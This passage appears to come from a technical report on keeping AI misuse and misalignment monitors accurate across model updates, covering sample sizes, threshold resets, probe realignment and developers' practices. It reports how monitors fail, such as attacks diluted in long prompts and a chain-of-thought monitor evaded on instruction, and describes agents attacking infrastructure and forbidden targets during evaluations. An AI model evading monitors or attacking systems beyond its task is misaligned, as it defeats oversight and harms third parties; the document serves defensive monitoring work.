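| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. Thirty rewordings of one request don't count as 30 independent cases, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss the others.

The same arithmetic applies to a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If 300 of them contain no misbehaviour, the rate among all unflagged transcripts is probably at most 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 misses in a million. To rule out a rate above 60 per million, a reviewer would need to read about 50,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour.

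Detecting a moderate decline takes more bad cases than most developers are likely to have. Suppose the true-positive rate was $p_1 = 80\%$ on the old model and is $p_2 = 70\%$ on the new one. With $\bar p$ for the average of the two rates, the usual formula for the number of bad cases needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 290$$

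The constants give a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting one this large. Medical researchers use the same formula and error rates to plan studies of diagnostic tests, as in *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests*, a study of dental anaesthesia. Detecting a drop from 80% to 40% takes only about 23 bad cases per model.

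Finding 290 cases by reading random traffic would usually be impractical. At the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4's traffic, a reviewer would have to read about 830,000 conversations.

A developer needs fewer cases if it tests the monitor on the same prompts with both models. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends McNemar's test for such paired comparisons. The test uses only the cases where the two results differ. Suppose the monitor catches 12% of the bad prompts only on the old model and 2% only on the new one. The true-positive rate has again fallen by ten points, but about 110 prompts are enough to detect the drop. Pairing is harder for a monitor of the model's conduct, because the new model may behave well where the old one misbehaved.

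The developer should also check the monitor's true-positive rate on each kind of misbehaviour separately. If the rate falls from 80% to 40% on one of ten equally common kinds, the overall rate falls by only four points. But with 30 cases of each kind, a measured rate of 80% is accurate only to within about 14 points, so the set can reveal a large drop on one kind but not a gradual decline.

### Auditing new transcripts

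*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested a complete cycle of detecting a problem, collecting labels and repairing the monitor. The monitor was the text classifier Llama Guard 3, with two small probes attached to its internal activations, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. Each probe estimated the probability that a verdict was wrong and reversed it if that probability was above one half.

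The cycle had five steps:

1. A running test watches for a sustained rise in verdicts that the probes consider doubtful, and raises an alarm.
2. The developer labels 300 new transcripts and refits the probes, leaving the classifier unchanged.
3. The developer tests the new probes on 300 other labelled transcripts. They pass if the share of unsafe content caught is no more than five percentage points below its old level, and the share of safe content blocked is no more than five points above.
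4. If they fail, the developer labels another 300 transcripts and tries again, up to four attempts in total.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, the developer fine-tunes the classifier.

The researchers simulated a change in traffic by gradually adding a category of harm that the probes hadn't seen in training. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. In a separate test, the alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached about 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with unchanged traffic.

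The cycle repaired the monitor without fine-tuning in 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels, including 300 for testing. Letting the audits continue until the available data ran out raised the number of repairs only to 87, so lack of labels wasn't the main reason for the remaining failures.

"Repaired" overstates the improvement in some of these cases. The new probes caught a larger share of unsafe content than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median improvement was 1.4 percentage points. The measured share was uncertain by three to seven points, about as much as the five-point tolerance, so chance probably decided some of the results.

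The experiment changed the traffic but not the monitored model. A developer who has just replaced a model already knows that something has changed and can start the audit without waiting for an alarm. But the same number of labels would reveal less. Sandoval and Topcu's audits contained plenty of unsafe content because they drew on the same mixture of traffic that had set off the alarm. If one transcript in 10,000 is unsafe, 300 random transcripts will almost certainly contain none, so the developer would have to include transcripts chosen because they look suspicious.

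### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the nine cells of their first group of updates, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold also worked for a small neural network used in place of the linear probe, though they required only that its false-positive rate end within a factor of two of the target.

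A new threshold can undo a shift or stretch in the scores, but it can't make the monitor better at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones. In the earlier example, harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 3. If an update lowers every score by 1, moving the threshold from 2.33 to 1.33 fully corrects for it. If the update instead lowers only the harmful scores, so that they centre on 2.6, the threshold that keeps the false-positive rate on target is still 2.33, and the true-positive rate stays at 61%.

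In most of Shire and Kim's nine cells, the true-positive rate after the reset was close to or above its value before the update. The exception was the update from Mistral-7B to its first instruction-tuned version. On one dataset, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before that update and 62.6% after the reset.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a similar shift in a model trained against a frozen probe. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless responses both fell, until the average harmful response scored below the threshold. A lower threshold might therefore have caught some of the harmful responses that the probe missed after training.

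If other teams rely on a monitor's scores, resetting one threshold may not be enough. One team might block the highest-scoring conversations while another only logs a wider set. Berlin's method lets every team keep its old settings by converting each new version's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 to 0.1%. In a test on credit-card fraud, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of legitimate transactions flagged 0.1005% of new ones. Berlin recommends checking the true-positive rate separately, because a useless detector can still have the right false-positive rate.

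A reset based on a finite set of prompts can miss its target by chance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between meeting a target on average and meeting it with high probability. The second guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Gao uses the following reasoning to find the smallest set that can provide it. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest of $m$ independent harmless scores and flags only scores above it. The true false-positive rate can exceed $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ scores came from the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this at or below 5% requires

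$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The result is 59 harmless cases for a 5% false-positive rate and 299 for a 1% rate. With 1,000 cases, the developer could guarantee a 1% limit by using the fifth-highest score as the threshold. The false-positive rate would then average about 0.5%, and in the example with means of 0 and 3, the true-positive rate would be about 66% instead of 75%.

The guarantee applies only if the stored cases come from the same population as the new ones. In Gao's test of a Qwen2.5-7B agent, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases, even though the model was unchanged. At a stricter threshold, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed malicious instructions.

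The threshold can instead be adjusted so that the monitor flags the same share of live traffic as before, which works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, this method cut the false-positive rate to less than a third of its target, and the true-positive rate fell to between 21% and 32%. Keeping the flagged share constant had made the monitor less sensitive even though more of the prompts were harmful.

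### Realigning the activations

If the monitor's scores rank examples less accurately than before, the developer can try realigning the new model's activations with the old model's, using the same kind of label-free map used to transfer a probe between different models.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, probe, fine-tune and layer. In 105 of them, the old probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in the other 111, so Duan never needed to adjust the scores, add a few labels or retrain a probe. Both random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, which shows that realignment recovered a real correspondence between the models.

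Shire and Kim got much less encouraging results when they kept the old probe and threshold and used stored harmless prompts to realign the activations, trying both a ridge map and a rotation.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Recovers at least half the lost AUROC, or raises it above 0.70 | False-positive rate at the old threshold within a factor of 1.5 of its target |
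| Result | 111 of 111 | Ridge map 0 of 27, rotation 14 of 27 |

The two results are compatible because the papers define success differently. AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on the threshold, so a map can restore AUROC without restoring the scores' values. Shire and Kim's realigned probes all passed a version of Duan's AUROC test, but the frozen probes had also passed it before any repair.

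Suppose a map restores the order of the scores but multiplies each one by 0.85. In the example with means of 0 and 3, AUROC stays at 0.983, but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.3% and the true-positive rate falls from 75% to 60%. Resetting the threshold after realignment would restore both rates. Something like this may have happened in Shire and Kim's experiments, because ridge maps tend to shrink activations towards the average, but their tests of this explanation gave mixed results.

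Under Duan's standard, a weak repair could also count as a success. The privacy probes started with an AUROC of 0.855 and lost 0.13 to 0.15, so they were still slightly above 0.70 before any repair. The actual repairs went well beyond the standard's minimum. They restored AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861 for privacy, and to between 0.954 and 0.958 for harmfulness, which was originally 0.951.

Realignment may be less reliable after more extensive training. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that tracked probes on two models through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Realignment closed much of the gap between the old probes and newly fitted ones, but it sometimes fell short of the new probes and sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe unchanged.

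### When to refit instead

A developer should usually reset the threshold first and then test the monitor on the private set of bad cases. If it still catches as many as before, there is little reason to change anything else. If it catches fewer, the choice between realigning and refitting depends mainly on the labels.

If the developer still has the labelled training prompts, refitting a monitor that judges prompts is usually better than realigning it, as it is when a probe moves to a different model. The old labels may be wrong for a monitor that judges conduct, and realignment can't correct a probe that learned which situations made the old model misbehave. The developer then needs new labels even to check whether a repair worked.

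A refitted probe is a new monitor, so it needs a new threshold and a test on cases it wasn't trained on. Its success doesn't show that the old probe still worked. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point with an experiment in which refitted probes were nearly perfect on all three versions of Gemma-9B. Only a frozen probe's score shows whether a probe carries over. If refitting also fails, the developer may need a monitor that reads text.

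Text classifiers have no activations from the monitored model to realign, but developers can reset their thresholds, fine-tune them or add a correcting probe like Sandoval and Topcu's. Across three classifiers and two datasets, that probe caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. In three of the six combinations, it also blocked more safe content.

Fine-tuning a monitor can make it block too much safe content, which a small probe helps to correct. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 after one of the failed repairs, using five random seeds. The share of unsafe content it caught rose by about six percentage points, but in four of the five runs it blocked too much safe content. After they added newly fitted probes, all five versions met the original standard.

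### Misbehaviour that nobody has stored

All these checks depend on known kinds of misbehaviour. A monitor could catch every stored bad case and still miss every case of a new kind, such as calculator hacking when it first appeared.

Random audits can reveal new behaviour if it is common enough to appear in the sample and the reviewers recognise it as harmful. Audits that begin only after an alarm can miss it. Sandoval and Topcu also introduced several categories of harm one after another, updating the monitor's baseline for normal traffic after each repair. In two of the five sequences, the monitor eventually raised no alarm when a new category arrived. No audit followed, so there were no labels to show whether the monitor was missing the new material.

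## What developers do with monitors when a new model is released

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all combine monitors that read a model's activations with monitors that read text. Only the activation monitors have to be refitted or translated when the model's internals change. The developers have described how these systems work and, to some extent, what they keep between releases. But many of the figures they publish with a release measure the new model or the whole set of safeguards, not the accuracy of any one monitor.

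### Which parts can carry over

| Developer | Reads the model's activations | Reads text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini models given a detection prompt |
| Anthropic | Probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | Activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Fast topic classifier, then a model trained to reason about safety |

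The Google row covers experiments by Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The Anthropic row covers the system that Cunningham and colleagues built. OpenAI had no older activation classifiers to carry over, because it introduced them with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). According to a summary of the card by the security company NeuralTrust, these classifiers can pause the output while a separate check determines whether to block it.

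In Google's version of such a cascade, the probe's score $s$ decides whether the more expensive language model reads a prompt at all:

- If $s \le \tau_1$, the prompt goes through.
- If $\tau_1 < s < \tau_2$, the language model decides.
- If $s \ge \tau_2$, the system treats the prompt as an attack.

Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cut computation by a factor of 40 with a similar arrangement.

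A cascade uses little compute because only a small share of prompts reach the language model, so the lower threshold, $\tau_1$, is important when the monitored model changes. Suppose harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and $\tau_1$ is set so that 8% of harmless prompts and about 94% of harmful ones score above it. If an update lowers every score by 1, only 72% of harmful prompts score above $\tau_1$, and the rest never reach the later stages. The share of harmless prompts above $\tau_1$ drops to 0.8%, so the developer would also see a welcome fall in compute use. A developer who keeps the language model but replaces the model under the probe therefore has to check the first stage separately.

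### What OpenAI keeps and what it adds

OpenAI's system cards give the clearest evidence of reuse. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as it had ChatGPT agent, and activated the safeguards that go with that rating. For GPT-5.2, it described its approach to safety mitigations as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That approach could still include retrained classifiers or new thresholds, so the monitors may not have been identical.

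For cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stronger safeguards at every launch since February 2026, when the company released the first model it rated highly capable in that field. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built on the GPT-5.6 safeguards, trained the model to refuse more, and gave its monitors more context from a user's other conversations. *Path to Astra* does not say whether OpenAI retrained the activation classifiers on Astra or how it set their thresholds.

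OpenAI also added a monitor for Astra's own conduct in production, similar to one it already used internally. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the internal system's four layers, in order: activation probes, a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. People respond after the final layer.

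Monitors for a model's conduct are probably the easiest text monitors to move to a newer model. Martin and Roger note that developers typically build them by prompting a general language model, whereas many misuse classifiers are fine-tuned for a single task. A developer can give the same prompt to a newer model without collecting labelled examples. But this also changes the monitor, so if OpenAI upgraded the reviewing model at the same time as the model under review, either upgrade could change the number of flags.

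### Google's tests changed the prompts

Kramár and colleagues kept the monitored model fixed and varied the text it read. Their main tests cover nine kinds of error, which fall into these groups:

| Prompts | Used in training | Used to set the threshold | Used in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts and short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless prompts that are hard to tell from attacks, short or over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
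| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmless and harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks | No | No | Yes |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards.) The list does not include a change of model. The researchers do apply their probe designs and methods to other models and domains, but this tests whether the approach works there, and a probe already trained on one model might still fail on another.

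Google's researchers left long prompts out of training because including them raised the cost more than tenfold. Google would bear that cost again each time it refitted a probe for a new model, so a design that learns from short prompts and still works on long ones makes refitting much more practical.

The simple probe that missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores 0. The average is 2 in a 100-token prompt but only 0.002 in a 100,000-token prompt. One of the new designs takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which gives 4 in both cases. But a long harmless prompt has many more runs that might score highly by chance. If users give longer tasks to a stronger model, false alarms could rise even with a newly fitted probe.

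Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe's accuracy varied a good deal with the random numbers used to start its training, especially for nonlinear probes. They trained many copies and kept those that did best on the validation data. A developer who compares one refitted probe with the old one could easily mistake a difference caused by these random numbers for an effect of the new model.

### Setting the threshold

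Google's researchers chose their monitors' thresholds using stored validation prompts. Google could run the same prompts through a new model and choose new thresholds. These would fit short prompts best, because the validation data contained no long or multi-turn prompts.

OpenAI says it also adjusts its safeguards after launch. For GPT-5.6, it began with conservative cyber safeguards that interrupted some legitimate work. It let users retry on a less capable model and said it would reduce the disruption over time. It planned the same for Astra. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, while a task running through the API stops.

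Starting with strict thresholds is sensible when nobody knows how the monitor will score the new model. When developers later loosen them, the evidence is one-sided, because users complain about false alarms and retry blocked prompts but don't report attacks that the monitor missed. Developers who adjust thresholds mainly in response to complaints will keep raising them, so they need a set of known bad cases to tell when to stop.

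### Testing the safeguards again

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company reproduces the attack, fixes the gap and tests again. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and began a new round of attacks.

Rerunning old attacks is a good way to check whether an old fix still works with a new model. It can't measure the monitor's miss rate, because OpenAI had already changed the safeguards to stop those attacks.

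The new model's own refusals can also hide a weaker monitor. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures describe the models before any monitor steps in. If $r$ is the share refused, and the monitor catches a share TPR of the harmful answers that remain, the share that gets through is

$$(1 - r)(1 - \text{TPR})$$

The monitor's rates below are invented.

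| | Sol | Astra, same monitor accuracy | Astra, half the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | 59% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Caught by the monitor, of the rest | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Gets through | 8.2% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Even with a monitor half as accurate, the system lets through fewer harmful answers than before. The monitor's true-positive rate could fall below 4% before the system let through as many harmful answers as it did with Sol. Users are safer in all of these cases, but in the last one the monitor catches almost nothing, and a developer who tests only the complete system wouldn't know.

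OpenAI tests its internal monitoring for misaligned behavior on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. The recorded incidents contain text from an older model, so after a release OpenAI also needs transcripts from the new model.

Those transcripts may contain very little misbehavior for a monitor to catch. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, with its safeguards set to monitor but not intervene. Sol, the older model, tried to attack the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. That is good news about Astra, but it leaves no attacks by Astra on which to test a monitor. OpenAI could use Sol's attempts, but it would then be testing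 the monitor on the old model again.

### Figures that look like before-and-after comparisons

OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. The true-positive rate can have risen tenfold only if the old safeguards caught a tenth or less of the harmful activity. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. The old system blocks 1,000 requests, of which 400 are harmful, and the new one blocks 10,000, of which 800 are harmful. Blocks have risen tenfold, but the true-positive rate has only doubled, and the false-positive rate has risen from 0.06% to about 0.9%. OpenAI's warning about friction for harmless users suggests that some of the reported increase comes from blocking harmless requests.

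Anthropic reported in February 2025 that an updated version of its first classifier system increased refusals by 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a later Anthropic system, described in 2026. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is an increase in refusals and the second is a refusal rate. Neither figure measures the share of harmful requests the classifiers catch.

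System cards often compare successive models on the same benchmark, usually with the monitors turned off. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed gore in 80.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 70.8%. OpenAI runs these tests without its system-level safeguards, so the drop reflects the model's own behavior. It also cautions that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, datasets and graders change.

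OpenAI's forecasts had the same problem. It predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour from old GPT-5.5 conversations, using the method of Williams and colleagues. As a check, it replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found that the predicted rates of disallowed content were off by a median factor of 1.2. But it could not fairly check its published forecast for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. Improving a test between releases is reasonable, but running the old version once more alongside the new one would preserve the comparison.

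The trade outlet Forkast reports that a monitor reading only Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11% of cases of misaligned conduct when the model had been told to evade the monitor. That figure is a poor guide to the monitor's accuracy in ordinary use. OpenAI's count of flags for Sol and Astra on the same internal tasks is a fairer comparison of the two releases, but it is still ambiguous.

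### Holding back a release

In November 2026, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, making release depend on the monitor being ready. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the aim as letting safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. OpenAI had taken a similar step on a smaller scale when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

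Delaying a release gives a developer time to refit probes, choose new thresholds and label the new model's transcripts, but it doesn't provide ordinary user traffic. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first and widen access later. The testers' work would be a good source of false alarms on legitimate security tasks, which are the hardest cases to tell from attacks, but a poor basis for estimating how often the monitor would flag other users.
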